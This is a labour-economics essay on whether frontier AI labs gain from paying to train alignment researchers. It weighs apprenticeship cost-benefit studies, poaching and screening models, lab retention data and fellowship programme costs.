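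It is hard to establish how far pay lags behind output at frontier labs. That would require records of what researchers earned and contributed before and after training, and even with full access to those records, a single researcher's contribution is difficult to price. Employers' estimates elsewhere suggest that the gap can be large. In a 1997 study by Barron, Berger and Black, cited by Acemoglu and Pischke, productivity growth associated with training was ten times as large as wage growth.

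### What German and Swiss employers recover

The best figures on what employers spend on training and recover from it come from apprenticeships. Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training has surveyed employers about apprenticeships since 1980, and Swiss researchers have used much the same method since 2000. Apprentices in both countries learn an occupation by working at a firm and attending a vocational school. Much of what they learn is transferable, and in Germany outside boards examine them on it at the end of the apprenticeship.

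*Apprenticeship training or external recruitment of skilled workers* (Wenzelmann, Schönfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses the latest German survey, in which 3,207 firms answered questions about the training year 2022/23. The paper adds up apprentices' pay, trainers' time, equipment and other expenses, then estimates what each firm would have paid other staff to do the apprentices' useful work, adjusting for speed. If an apprentice is half as productive as a skilled worker, an hour of the apprentice's skilled work counts as half an hour of the skilled worker's wages.

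The average firm spent €26,210 per apprentice per year and got back €18,124, almost all of it from the apprentice's work, for a net cost of €8,086. Firms made a net gain on about 26% of apprentices but lost more than €20,000 a year on about 16%. In three-year occupations, the net cost fell from €11,818 in the first year to €3,534 in the third, mainly because apprentices did more skilled work.

Firms that keep their apprentices avoid the cost of hiring. Firms spent an average of €13,689 to recruit and settle in a skilled worker from outside, although half spent less than €5,700. But many apprentices leave. One year after training, 62% were still at the firm that trained them, and after three years 45% were.

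The net cost per apprentice over three years is about €23,000, so if 62% of apprentices stay, the firm must recover about €37,000 from each one who does. Savings on hiring cover less than €14,000 of that. The other €23,000 or so has to come from paying former apprentices less than their work is worth, or from benefits that the survey did not price, such as a better reputation. This rough estimate is only indirect evidence of wage compression, because it combines averages from different groups of firms and the survey did not compare pay with output after training.

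Swiss firms do better during the training itself. Gehret, Kuhn and Schweri (2025), in *Lohnt sich die Ausbildung von Lernenden?* ("Is training apprentices worthwhile?"), surveyed 6,686 training firms about the same year. The average firm spent about 28,000 Swiss francs a year per apprentice and got back about 32,500, a net gain of roughly 4,500. About 71% of apprenticeships produced a net gain. *Return on investment of apprenticeship systems for enterprises*, a review of cost-benefit studies, found that a large share of firms can recover their spending by the end of training.

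Costs are similar in Switzerland and Germany. But when Gehret and colleagues converted the German figures to francs, Swiss apprentices' work was worth about 80% more. This is partly because Swiss apprentices spend less time on exercises and more on productive work. The method probably also adds to the gap, since the same hour of work is counted as worth more where other staff earn more.

The net gain in the first Swiss survey, published in 2003, surprised its authors and their German colleagues. The usual explanation for the difference is labour-market regulation. Employment protection, collective pay agreements and works councils make German workers less likely to move, so firms can pay former apprentices somewhat less than they produce and recover the cost of training over time. Swiss workers move more freely. According to Ruff, Gehret and Schweri (2026), in *Weiterbeschäftigung von Lernenden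 nach Abschluss der beruflichen Grundbildung*, a study of what happens to apprentices after they qualify, Swiss firms keep an average of only 44% of them for a year. Firms that cannot count on keeping their apprentices try to cover their costs before the apprenticeship ends.

Changes within Germany support this explanation. Jansen and colleagues (2015), cited by Gehret and colleagues, found that after the government began loosening labour-market rules in 2003, German firms reduced their net training costs by giving apprentices more productive work.

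The Swiss results broadly fit Becker's prediction, since apprentices produce more than they earn and the difference pays for their training. Evidence that employers pay for general training themselves comes from the German firms that still have a net cost when training ends, and from the 29% of Swiss apprenticeships that bring the employer no net gain.

### From apprenticeships to alignment research

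German firms can recover training costs later partly because national institutions restrain pay and job changes. Alignment researchers bargain individually, and those with several offers can use them to raise their pay. Frontier labs would need another source of wage compression, and their computing power provides one only against employers that have much less of it.

Most Swiss firms recover their costs during training, which requires paying trainees much less than the value of their work. German firms spent an average of €15,808 a year on an apprentice's pay and benefits, a small fraction of an Anthropic fellow's stipend. An apprentice also stays for three or four years, long enough to become nearly as productive as a skilled worker, whereas a four-month fellowship may end around when the fellow becomes useful.

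The surveys also average over thousands of firms and many occupations. A bank or garage that trains an apprentice rarely has to worry about one particular rival. But there are so few frontier labs that if one expanded its alignment team, it could raise pay for everyone with the right skills and reduce the return other labs get from people they have already trained.

One Swiss finding seems relevant to such a market. Ruff and colleagues found that firms that had great difficulty hiring skilled workers were more likely than other firms to want to keep their apprentices, but kept a smaller share of them, probably because the same shortage gave apprentices more jobs to choose from. Senior alignment researchers are similarly scarce, so labs have the strongest reason to train their own when rivals are also most eager to hire them.

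## What a lab loses when rivals hire its trainees

Wage compression gives a lab a reason to train researchers and its rivals a reason to hire them. If training adds $200,000 a year to a researcher's output but only $100,000 to their pay, whichever lab employs the researcher keeps the other $100,000.

The poaching externality is the share of that money that goes to a later employer. The departure of trained workers, which Pigou complained about in 1912, does not create an externality by itself. Margaret Stevens argued in 1994 that poaching makes the private return on training differ from its return to society as long as wages are below output, according to *Does Poaching Distort Training?* (Moen and Rosén, 2002). In Becker's market, where pay equals output, the rival gains nothing. *Poaching and Firm Sponsored Training* (Mohrenweiser, Backes-Gellner and Zwick, 2011) cites a 1996 paper by Stevens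 among those showing that poaching can reduce the number of trainees or end training altogether.

Daron Acemoglu reached a similar conclusion in 1997 without assuming poaching in the usual sense. In his model, workers lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to training. They then bargain with a new employer while unemployed, so it pays them less than their skills are worth. The worker and the first employer would like the new employer to share the cost of training, but they cannot make a contract with a company they have not yet met.

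### Who receives the return

Take the year of training that costs $250,000 and adds $200,000 a year to output for three years. Suppose pay rises by $100,000 a year at any lab. Suppose also that the researcher has a 20% chance of leaving for a rival at the end of the first year after training, and the same chance at the end of the second if they are still there. The lab has an 80% chance of employing them in the second year and a 64% chance in the third, so its expected return is

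$100,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = $244,000

Rivals expect the remaining $56,000 of the employers' share. The trainee receives $300,000 wherever they work.

The lab refuses to provide the training because it would spend $250,000 and gain only $244,000. Yet the training would produce $350,000 more than it costs. If the trainee accepted $6,000 less during the training year, the lab would break even and the trainee would still be $294,000 better off.

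Poaching is enough to make the lab refuse the training here, but it accounts for little of the gap between what the training is worth and what the lab receives. Of the $356,000 that the lab doesn't receive, $300,000 goes to the trainee. Even if nobody ever left, the lab would refuse any training that cost more than $300,000.

If the lab and the trainee can divide the cost however they like, they will accept any training that costs less than their combined return of $544,000. The only worthwhile training they refuse costs between $544,000 and $600,000. For example, they would refuse training that cost $560,000 because they would lose $16,000 between them, although rivals would gain $56,000. A lab that has to pay for everything itself refuses all training that costs more than $244,000. Most of the worthwhile training that labs refuse in this example is therefore lost because the trainee does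 not contribute.

The next table keeps the 20% chance of leaving and changes how much of the training's value employers keep.

| Amount the employer keeps each year | Training lab expects | Rivals expect | Trainee receives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $600,000 |
| $50,000 | $122,000 | $28,000 | $450,000 |
| $100,000 | $244,000 | $56,000 | $300,000 |
| $150,000 | $366,000 | $84,000 | $150,000 |

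Rivals gain most in the last row, the only one where the lab would pay the full $250,000 itself. In the first row there is no externality, and the lab would pay for none of the training. So there can be plenty of training even when the poaching externality is large.

### Why rivals may gain nothing

Moen and Rosén doubt that the rivals' $56,000 is really a gain. In their model, some employers train people and others make better use of people who are already trained, so some movement between them is desirable. An employer that wants a trained worker has to spend money opening a post and then wait for someone to fill it. Employers keep opening posts until the expected profit from one more only just covers its cost. At that point

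W = Y − K(r + q)/q

Y is the present value of what the worker will produce at the new employer, and W is the present value of their pay there. K is the cost of opening the post, q is the rate at which such posts fill, and r is the interest rate. If a post costs $50,000 to open and takes six months to fill on average, and the interest rate is 5%, the employer breaks even when Y exceeds W by $51,250.

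Training does not change K. If it adds $200,000 to what the worker will produce at the new employer, competition raises the pay offered by about $200,000, and that employer still keeps roughly $51,250. Rivals therefore get no return from the training, just as a lab got none when the gap between output and pay was a flat $50,000.

The training employer and the worker must also act in their joint interest. One way is a long-term contract that recovers the cost of training through lower pay at first, then pays the worker the full value of their output once trained. The employer then loses nothing when the worker leaves, and the worker moves only when the new job is worth giving up that pay. Under such contracts, Moen and Rosén find that the market provides the right amount of training and movement, even though hiring is slow and expensive.

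Their second, more surprising result is that if employers cannot commit to future pay, and later pay trained workers less than they produce, workers put too much effort into looking for other jobs and rivals open too many posts. For example, a move might raise a researcher's output by $50,000 but cost $80,000 in recruiting and interviews, a net loss of $30,000. But if the lab was paying the researcher $100,000 less than they produced, the researcher and the rival have $150,000 to share before paying those costs, so the move goes ahead.

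In these conditions there is usually less training than would be ideal, but Moen and Rosén conclude in the published version of the paper (2004) that subsidies reduce welfare. Excessive movement lowers the value of training to society by as much as it lowers its value to the employer and the worker. In the running example, if rivals spend their whole $56,000 on recruiting, the training is worth $544,000 to society, so a subsidy that led to training costing $560,000 would waste $16,000. In the working paper, they acknowledge that a subsidy might help if the government also discouraged excessive movement.

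*Training and Search On the Job* (Lentz and Roys, 2023) shows that bidding between employers can also remove the externality. In its model, the new employer has to match the most that the old one would pay. If training is worth $200,000 a year to both labs, the old lab will bid up to $200,000 a year more for a trained researcher than for an untrained one, and the new lab has to match that. Acemoglu gets a different result because his workers are unemployed when they bargain, so they have no current employer to bid for them.

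The new lab does gain if it can make better use of the training. Suppose the training is worth $240,000 a year there, and the lab pays the researcher $200,000 more and keeps $40,000. With the same 20% chance of leaving, rivals employ the researcher for 0.56 years on average, so their expected gain is $22,400. Lentz and Roys call this gain a future employer externality. Training may instead be excessive if it is worth less to the employers that workers move to.

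### Whether frontier labs fit these models

Alignment researchers can usually look for a new job while they still have one, so competing offers are more realistic for them than the unemployment Acemoglu assumes. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes counteroffers that OpenAI reportedly made to staff who might join Safe Superintelligence, a startup. Some included retention bonuses of more than $2 million, on top of $20 million or more in extra equity. The employer that wins such a contest may have to pay the researcher nearly as much as they are worth to it. But offers of this size suggest that OpenAI had been paying these people far less than it thought they were worth. The bidding was also for top researchers, and less visible contributors may attract only one outside offer, or none.

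Researchers choose labs for reasons besides pay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose a technical approach. A researcher who wants these things may accept a salary well below the value of their work at the new lab, so the new lab keeps some of the return on their earlier training.

Moen and Rosén's results also depend on workers with different levels of training looking for different jobs. Otherwise, the extra job openings that better-trained workers attract also help people with less training, so the better-trained workers don't get the full benefit of their training. Labs roughly meet this assumption, since they advertise fellowships for newcomers and require several years' experience for many staff posts. But applications don't show research taste very clearly, so a lab that wants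 future research leads will interview many people who lack it.

The assumption that rivals keep opening posts until the profit disappears is harder to judge. Each firm in the model hires only one person, so an existing lab that advertises another job counts as a new firm. Labs have opened many posts. But if a shortage of managers or computing power limits the size of a rival's alignment team, the rival may not open more posts when more trained researchers become available, and it can then keep a profit on those it hires. Moen and Rosén acknowledge that their case against subsidies may fail if the number of hiring firms is fixed.

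The greatest difficulty is that Moen and Rosén assume that the employer and trainee choose the amount of training that is best for them both, even where the employer cannot commit to later pay. A junior researcher who cannot hold a lab to a promise of mentoring may be unwilling to give up much salary for it. If so, the lab will refuse to train, because the training costs $250,000 and the lab's own gain is only $244,000. A $6,000 subsidy would bring about training worth $544,000 to the lab and the researcher, a surplus of $294,000, even if recruiting used up all of the rivals' gain. The case against subsidies is therefore strong when a lab and a trainee have jointly judged the training not worth its cost, but much weaker when the lab refuses because the trainee does not share the cost.

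A researcher may also take research findings to a rival, though the original lab keeps them too. Heggedal, Moen and Preugschat (2015) study this case in *Productivity Spillovers through Labor Mobility in Search Equilibrium*. In their model, some firms pay to innovate and others imitate them by hiring their workers. An innovating firm that loses its worker can continue with a replacement, although finding one is expensive.

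In this model, a subsidy raises welfare when firms cannot commit to future pay. It draws in more innovating firms, which makes workers harder to replace. Firms therefore pay informed workers more to stay, and fewer imitators enter. If a firm is worth nothing after its worker leaves, the model reproduces Moen and Rosén's result. This contrast suggests a stronger case for subsidising a lab's discoveries than for subsidising its workers' skills, though in alignment research the same projects often produce both.

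### How often researchers change labs

The most detailed public figures cover technical staff in general. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire published retention rates, reported by Nolan, for people hired over the previous two years. Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost eleven times as likely in the case of DeepMind.

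If these rates describe people two full years after they were hired, about 11% of Anthropic's recruits and 18% of OpenAI's left each year. If they include people hired only a few months earlier, the yearly rates are higher. The lab in the running example breaks even on training when about 18% of researchers leave each year. At Anthropic's rate, it would expect a return of about $269,000 and provide the training. At OpenAI's rate, it would expect about $249,000, just short of breaking even. The example's figures are invented, so we can't infer much from them about either company's actual decisions. But ordinary differences in retention can matter when the return on training is close to its cost.

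Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results in August. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

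A fast-growing lab can have a high ratio even if many people leave. Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If those rates applied in 2025, departures that year would have equalled about 7% of Anthropic's January staff and 21% of OpenAI's. These estimates are rough because the growth figures are averages for the period since 2022.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% went to a competitor. A lab loses its return on training whenever someone leaves, even if they retire or take up unrelated work, but only a move to an employer that uses the training can create a poaching externality.

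Neither set of figures separates alignment teams from other teams, and no public source seems to give a retention rate for them. Zeki also leaves out managers, so it may miss some research leads. The best-known move by an alignment researcher is Jan Leike's from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Nolan recounts in a 2025 article that Leike criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Nolan also writes that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they worried that OpenAI was expanding its technology without sufficient safeguards.

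These cases confirm that people who care about safety move between labs, as Farquhar and Shah's account of where their team's advisees work also suggests. But they involve established researchers with strong views about their employer, so they do not show how often a junior researcher leaves soon after a lab has paid to train them. Someone who leaves over safety might also have accepted less money to stay at a lab they trusted, so retention on alignment teams could be better or worse than elsewhere in the same company.

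When a researcher leaves, a lab can lose more than its return on training. Axios notes that a departure can also interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and force the company to recruit again. These losses may be larger than the $100,000 a year in the example, but most of them occur no matter who trained the researcher. They discourage training only if they are larger for researchers the lab has trained than for others it could have hired.

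### How common poaching is in Germany

Most departures are not poaching, because an employer may be happy to see someone go. Mohrenweiser and colleagues separated poaching from other departures in German apprenticeship records from 1999 to 2003. They compared apprentices who finished in the same occupation, at the same firm and in the same year. Pay differed slightly within these groups, by an average of €2.42 a day, and the researchers took higher pay as a sign that the firm thought an apprentice was more productive.

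They counted a departure as poaching if the apprentice earned more than every apprentice the firm kept, both at the end of training and in their first skilled job. They looked only at people who moved to a new employer within ten days and stayed in the same occupation.

About 10% of apprentices moved this quickly, and 9.6% of those moves counted as poaching. Around 2.9% of training firms lost at least one apprentice to poaching. That share rises to 4.1% under a looser definition, which requires only that the apprentice earned more than the average of those who stayed. Both figures are probably too low for training firms as a whole, because the method cannot cover firms that had only one apprentice or kept none.

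Poaching also seemed to be a temporary problem. Over five years, 80% of the affected firms experienced it only once, typically when business was weak and they could not match outside offers. A 2013 version of the study reported that affected firms took on slightly fewer new apprentices, while the version published in 2019 concluded that they hardly changed their training. Firms that lost someone from an expensive blue-collar occupation did take on fewer new apprentices the following year.

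Stockinger and Zwick (2017), in *Apprentice Poaching in Regional Labor Markets*, applied the same method to about 135,000 apprentices and found that firms had poached 0.6% of them. Poaching was more likely where more local employers employed people in the same occupation, but firms that lost apprentices to poaching did not respond by training less.

The threat of poaching may do harm even where poaching is rare. These studies cover firms that already train apprentices, and the firms that fear poaching most may have decided not to. A firm that raises an apprentice's pay to prevent a move also loses part of its return on the training, but the figures don't count it as poached. At a frontier lab, the move that hurts the lab may come two years after training, once a researcher has published something good, and a ten-day window would miss it.

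### What local competition does to Swiss training

A Swiss study, *Firm-sponsored Training and Poaching Externalities in Regional Labor Markets* (Muehlemann, 2008), looked for the effect of the mere threat of poaching. It used surveys of 7,593 firms from 2000 and 2004, including many that trained nobody. It defined a local labour market as the towns within a 30-minute drive of a regional centre, then measured the number of firms in the same industry per hectare there.

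A firm was about 2 to 3% less likely to train apprentices where this density was 10% higher. This is a relative change, so a 30% chance would fall to a little over 29%. Among firms that did train, the number of apprentices was less than 1% lower. Competition therefore seems to affect mainly whether a firm trains at all, a decision that the German studies of poached firms cannot measure.

Dense areas differ from remote ones in other ways, but Muehlemann's estimates stayed similar when he allowed for fixed differences between regions. A later version, Muehlemann and Wolter (2011), gives stronger evidence that poaching is the reason firms in dense areas train less. They found that the threat of poaching mattered only where the employer paid for the training. If city firms trained less simply because schools or rents were different, we would expect the same pattern among firms whose apprentices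 covered their own costs.

Stockinger and Zwick suggest another explanation for at least part of the effect. They also found less training where competition was stronger in Germany, but the effect was much smaller, with 0.2 to 0.5% fewer apprentices for a 10% rise in density. Their sample included only firms that trained. They argue that employers in competitive areas have less need to train their own apprentices because they can hire more and better ones who have left other firms, at relatively low cost. The first firm had not tried very hard to keep many of those apprentices.

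Frontier labs resemble the Swiss firms that stand to lose when rivals hire their trainees, because they pay for training before they know who will stay. We cannot predict from the Swiss estimates what would happen if a fourth or fifth lab opened nearby. The estimates do suggest that a lab worried about rivals might keep its existing fellowship at nearly the same size but never start a programme that teaches contributors to lead.

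## Trial periods that reveal who is good

The argument so far has treated all trainees as equally able. In practice, a lab doesn't know how good a new fellow will be, and often the fellow doesn't either. After four months of watching the fellow work, the lab has a much better idea. Economists call this screening. It can give an employer a reason to pay for general training, but only if other employers don't also learn how able the trainee is.

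### When only the employer knows

*Why Do Firms Train?* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1996) assumes that nobody knows a young worker's ability at first, and that by the end of training the current employer knows it but other employers don't. Other employers can see how much training someone has had, but they can't tell whether the person left by choice or because the employer didn't want them.

In the model, a trained worker produces

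y = a(t)η

where η is the worker's ability and a(t) is a multiplier that rises with the amount of training, t. Training therefore adds more to the output of able people.

Suppose a lab takes on 100 juniors. Without training, half would produce $400,000 a year and the other half $200,000. Training raises everyone's output by half, to $600,000 and $300,000. The lab then lets the 50 less able researchers go, and five of the able ones leave for reasons such as a partner's job in another city. A rival can't tell which of these 55 leavers are able, so it offers any of them the group's average output, about $327,000. The lab can keep its remaining 45 researchers for roughly the same pay. Each produces $600,000, so the lab gains about $273,000 a year on each.

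Without the training, leavers would have earned about $218,000 and the lab would have gained $182,000 on each researcher it kept. The training raises the gain on each researcher kept by $91,000 a year, which averages about $41,000 across all 100 trainees. If the increase lasted three years, the lab would be willing to spend up to $123,000 per trainee on skills that any rival could use.

The result depends on training increasing output more for able people than for others. If training added $100,000 to everyone's output, leavers' pay would also rise by $100,000, and the lab's gain would stay at $182,000.

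The value of training to the lab also depends on how many able people leave. If 25 of the 50 left, rivals would think better of leavers and offer them $400,000, and the training would be worth only about $17,000 a year per trainee to the lab. Better outside pay also encourages more people to leave. Acemoglu and Pischke show that the same economy can settle into either few departures and a lot of training, or many departures and little training. They suggest that Germany resembled the first and the United States the second.

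Rivals can also try to hire the people the lab has kept. But the lab will match an offer for anyone worth the salary, so a rival tends to get the people the lab is happy to lose. In the model, these offers reduce training but do not end it.

### German apprentices who left for the army

To test this theory, Acemoglu and Pischke needed people who had left their employer for reasons unrelated to their ability. West Germany had drafted young men since 1957, and the army screened them little beyond a medical examination. If the theory is right, apprentices who left for military service should be better on average than those who left for other reasons, and later employers should pay them more. They might even earn as much as those who stayed, because they had left the one employer that could profit from knowing their ability.

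The data came from two surveys, in 1979 and 1985/86, each covering about 30,000 workers. Acemoglu and Pischke studied men who had completed an apprenticeship and worked full time in the private sector. About 80% had initially stayed with the firm that trained them, and 3 to 5% had left for military service. Across both surveys, stayers earned about 3.2% more than those who had left for other reasons, and military leavers earned about 3.8% more. If apprentices had mainly learned skills specific to the firm, or if everyone could see who was able, military leavers should have earned less than stayers.

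That last comparison is the most interesting and the least certain. So few men had left for the army that their true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 7%, so they may have earned less than stayers. In manufacturing, where training costs firms most, the stayers' advantage disappeared in one survey and the military leavers' advantage in the other. Military leavers were also no more likely than other leavers to use a computer at work, which Acemoglu and Pischke treat as a sign of ability. In a separate sample of 526 men, those who had served earned slightly less, which is evidence against military service itself having raised earnings. In the published article, Acemoglu and Pischke (1998) wrote only that the data gave their predictions "some support", which seems fair.

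The outside exams let other German firms see what an apprentice has learned. Acemoglu and Pischke later argued that uncertainty about the training itself therefore cannot explain why German firms pay for it. In their theory, the employer's advantage is knowing how able the apprentice is.

### Free courses at temporary-help agencies

American temporary-help agencies that paid for computer courses in the 1990s seem unlikely to have gained from them, because yearly staff turnover was above 350% and almost any office could use the skills taught. Autor (2001), in *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, studied the agencies using a 1994 government survey of 1,002 branches and 333,888 of their workers. About 78% of branches offered training. Workers usually took it in unpaid hours before or between assignments, so the agencies could not recover the cost by cutting pay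 during the course.

Autor argues that training both attracts able people and reveals who they are. A quick learner gets more from a free course and is more likely to win a permanent job with it. An agency that offers courses but pays a little less on assignments therefore appeals to people who expect to do well and puts off those who don't. It tests them before and after the course, so it knows who is good before its clients do. Until the clients find out, it can pay its best workers less than they are worth.

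The pay figures fit this account. Branches that offered computer training paid about 2% less than local competitors for similar work. The gap was 2.5% where anyone could take the training in advance, and nearly 5% when Autor compared branches of the same company. Branches that offered training also set stricter requirements for applicants, so weaker staff are unlikely to explain the lower pay. Autor calculated that these agencies needed to hold back about 1.4% of pay to cover training costs, which is close to the gap he found.

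Trainees seem to have got a better chance of a permanent job in return. In a separate survey, clients were about 60% more likely in any month to permanently hire a worker from a branch that offered training.

Autor also found more free training where agencies faced more local competition. In his model, an agency that has to offer workers a better deal finds it cheaper to add training than to raise pay. Swiss firms, by contrast, were less likely to take apprentices where they had more rivals nearby. If labs compete for promising newcomers as these agencies do, another lab might lead to more fellowships.

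But a course cost an agency $118 per trainee on average in 1995, so a small advantage lasting a few months was enough to pay for it. A lab fellowship costs roughly a thousand times as much.

### When everyone can see who is good

*Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) makes the opposite assumption about information. In its model, talent is useful throughout an industry and is revealed only on the job, but everyone can then see it. Workers cannot commit to staying with the employer that discovered them, and they cannot afford to pay for their own trial.

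Suppose a trial costs a lab $100,000, net of any useful work the trainee does, and one trainee in ten proves worth $3 million more over a career than the others. Ten trials cost $1 million and find one such star on average, so the field gains $2 million. If only the lab that ran the trials knows who the star is, it can break even by keeping $1 million of the $3 million and letting the star have the rest. If the result is public, rivals bid the star's pay up by the full $3 million, so the lab loses its $1 million and has no reason to run the trials.

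Partial secrecy leads to some trials, but too few. A lab that keeps a third of a star's extra value will try anyone with at least a one-in-ten chance of being a star. For the field, a one-in-thirty chance would justify the $100,000. Applicants with chances between those two don't get a trial, although the field would gain from giving them one.

Terviö's title refers to a further problem, that known but unremarkable people become too expensive. Suppose a lab has one post and can hire an experienced researcher known to be worth $150,000 more than an ordinary trainee. Trying a newcomer instead would be worth $200,000 to the field on average, which is a tenth of $3 million less the $100,000 cost of the trial. But the lab would pay for the trial, and the gain would go to the star. The lab would therefore offer the experienced researcher up to $250,000 more than a newcomer, which is $100,000 more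 than the difference in the value of their work, and a newcomer who might have been a star would not be hired.

Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, tested the idea on four decades of results from football managers, whose records are public. Judged by those records, more than a fifth of the experienced managers that clubs hired were worse than the average recent newcomer. About 40% fell below the hiring standard that would have maximized average ability in the long run. Clubs made this mistake often, but replacing that 40% with newcomers would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations.

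Ferreira and Nikolowa (2022), in *Talent Discovery and Poaching under Asymmetric Information*, replied to Terviö that employers regain their reason to look for talent if they can keep their findings private. In their model, good managers are worth more to more productive firms. When everyone knows who is good, the best managers at less productive firms move to more productive ones. When only the current employer knows, it keeps its best managers and loses mediocre ones. Less productive firms then discover more talent, and more productive firms poach more.

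That division of labour resembles the one between frontier labs and the universities and nonprofit fellowships they hire from. But in the model the discoverers keep their best people, whereas a university can rarely match a lab's offer. Ferreira and Nikolowa also cite a 2020 study of schoolteachers by Michael Bates that looks closer to alignment research. Where every school in a district could see teachers' performance scores, better teachers were more likely to move to another school in that district, generally a better one.

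### How much a paper reveals

Published papers give other employers some information about a researcher's ability, as those scores did for teachers. More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. On this evidence alone, alignment research looks more like Terviö's market than Acemoglu and Pischke's.

But a paper is a poor guide to a fellow's research taste. Anthropic's mentors suggest project ideas, and fellows choose among them and develop them with the mentor. A reader can see that the experiments worked, but the mentor also knows which bad ideas the fellow dropped without prompting, how long a simple bug took to fix, and how much of the analysis was the mentor's own. So after four months, the lab has a real advantage over its rivals in deciding whom to hire.

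The advantage probably doesn't last long enough to pay for many trials. If the star's extra $3 million is spread evenly over ten years, it comes to $300,000 a year, so the lab needs more than three years to recover the $1 million that ten trials cost. But a researcher who joins the staff and leads a project or two may well be known throughout the field in two years. Even if the lab kept the whole $300,000 in both years, it would be $400,000 short.

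Rivals also have little reason to think badly of people who leave a lab. Researchers sometimes leave over safety policy, as Jan Leike did, and a fellow who doesn't join the host lab may have preferred another offer. When leaving is such weak evidence of low ability, outsiders pay leavers more, as in the example where half the able researchers left, and the lab keeps less of the return on training.

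Bar-Isaac, Jewitt and Leaver (2019), in *Outplacement, Training, and Recruitment*, study what an employer would choose to tell rivals about its workers if it could commit to a policy in advance. When training is expensive but worthwhile, and trainees can't pay for it, the best policy can be to reveal everything about people who don't suit the firm and nothing about those who do. The people who don't suit the firm find good jobs elsewhere. Those who stay accept lower pay because rivals can't pick out the best of them, and the savings fund everyone's training. Leavers may therefore earn more on average than stayers. Bar-Isaac and colleagues compare the policy to the help that consultancies give departing staff.

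A lab that followed this policy would write glowing, detailed references for the fellows it did not want and keep the best ones' names off papers. Anthropic does nearly the reverse by aiming for every fellow to produce public work. In the model, an employer that provides no training also reveals everything, because it has no training costs to recover. Anthropic does train its fellows, so its openness suggests it does not rely on keeping their ability hidden to recover the cost, or it values the papers more than the advantage it gives up.

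### Bidding for people who are already known

If labs try too few newcomers, Terviö's model predicts very high pay for the few people whose talent is already public. Pay at the top of the field is high. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. OpenAI's reported counteroffers to departing staff are smaller but still far above any advertised salary.

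In the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) asks how much of the apparent scarcity of talent is a failure to discover it. As a rough calculation, $100 million would pay for about 700 fellowships at $140,000 each. If even one of those fellows became as valuable as the person Meta was bidding for, and Meta could keep the gain, the fellowships would have been at least as good a use of the money.

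A company might still prefer to bid because it expects to lose anyone it discovers, which is Terviö's explanation. It may also think that fewer than one fellow in 700 is that good, or want someone who can lead a large project now, when even a brilliant fellow would need years to learn how. Terviö's model leaves out this last reason because its trials only reveal talent, but the reason seems important in a field where research leads take so long to develop. The offers also went mainly to people known for making models more capable, so they are weaker evidence about the market for alignment researchers.

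Selection rates don't settle the matter either. Anthropic rejected more than 98% of applicants to its autumn 2025 fellowship, but most of those rejected may have had less than a one-in-thirty chance of being outstanding. A lab could learn more by admitting a few applicants a year at random from just below the cut-off and seeing how they did.

### What the labs' own programmes are for

Anthropic has published the most detail about its schemes. It first announced the Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, meant to speed up safety research and develop talent. The current four-month term is better for screening, because a mentor who can take only one fellow at a time can try three people a year instead of two.

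The Anthropic Residency, which took applications until 22 November 2026, is for people who have led ambitious technical work, such as professors, founders and senior engineers. They do not need a background in machine learning. Residents get a mentor, a computing budget, access to frontier models and time for private study. A third scheme, described in Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, recruits researchers in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law from January to May 2027.

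| Programme | Length | Pay at a yearly rate | Pay for the whole placement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fellows Program | 4 months | $200,000 | $65,000 |
| Conceptual Reasoning Fellow | 4 months | $300,000–$500,000 | $100,000–$167,000 |
| Residency, shortest | 6 weeks | $350,000–$500,000 | $40,000–$58,000 |
| Residency, longest | 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 | $175,000–$250,000 |

OpenAI's fellows stay about five months but have no access to its internal systems, so the company probably learns less about how they would perform as staff. Students on placement at Google work inside research teams, where colleagues can watch them closely. But if a student then returns to university, rivals have time to read the resulting paper and make an offer.

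These programmes could be training, recruitment, a cheap way to get research done, or a contribution to the public. The published figures on the Fellows Program are enough to test some of these possibilities.

The fellowship is an expensive way to recruit. Over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic, so at $140,000 a fellowship, each hire cost up to $400,000. That is nearly a year's salary for an alignment researcher in the middle of Anthropic's range. The price is easier to justify if a bad hire is very costly, or if the fellowships produce enough other benefits.

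The fellows' research may well justify what the programme costs. Over four months, a staff researcher on a mid-range salary costs about $142,000, before benefits and equity, while a fellow costs about $80,000 in stipend and mentoring. If both use the same amount of computing, the fellow is the cheaper researcher as long as they produce at least 56% as much. Some fellows clearly produce a good deal. Anthropic describes a method that a fellow developed for blocking new jailbreaks as a key part of the safeguards on its models. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, an Anthropic advert for someone to run the programme said that fellows contributed to most of the company's recent alignment papers and the programme to most of its recent hires. Adverts present jobs favourably, but this still makes it hard to believe that the fellowships are mainly charity.

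If the value of fellows' research covers most of the cost of a fellowship, the fellowship is close to a free trial. Anthropic then has reason to run it even if rivals can see who the best fellows are, just as Swiss firms train apprentices whose work pays for their training. Terviö's problem is worst where trainees produce little of value during the trial.

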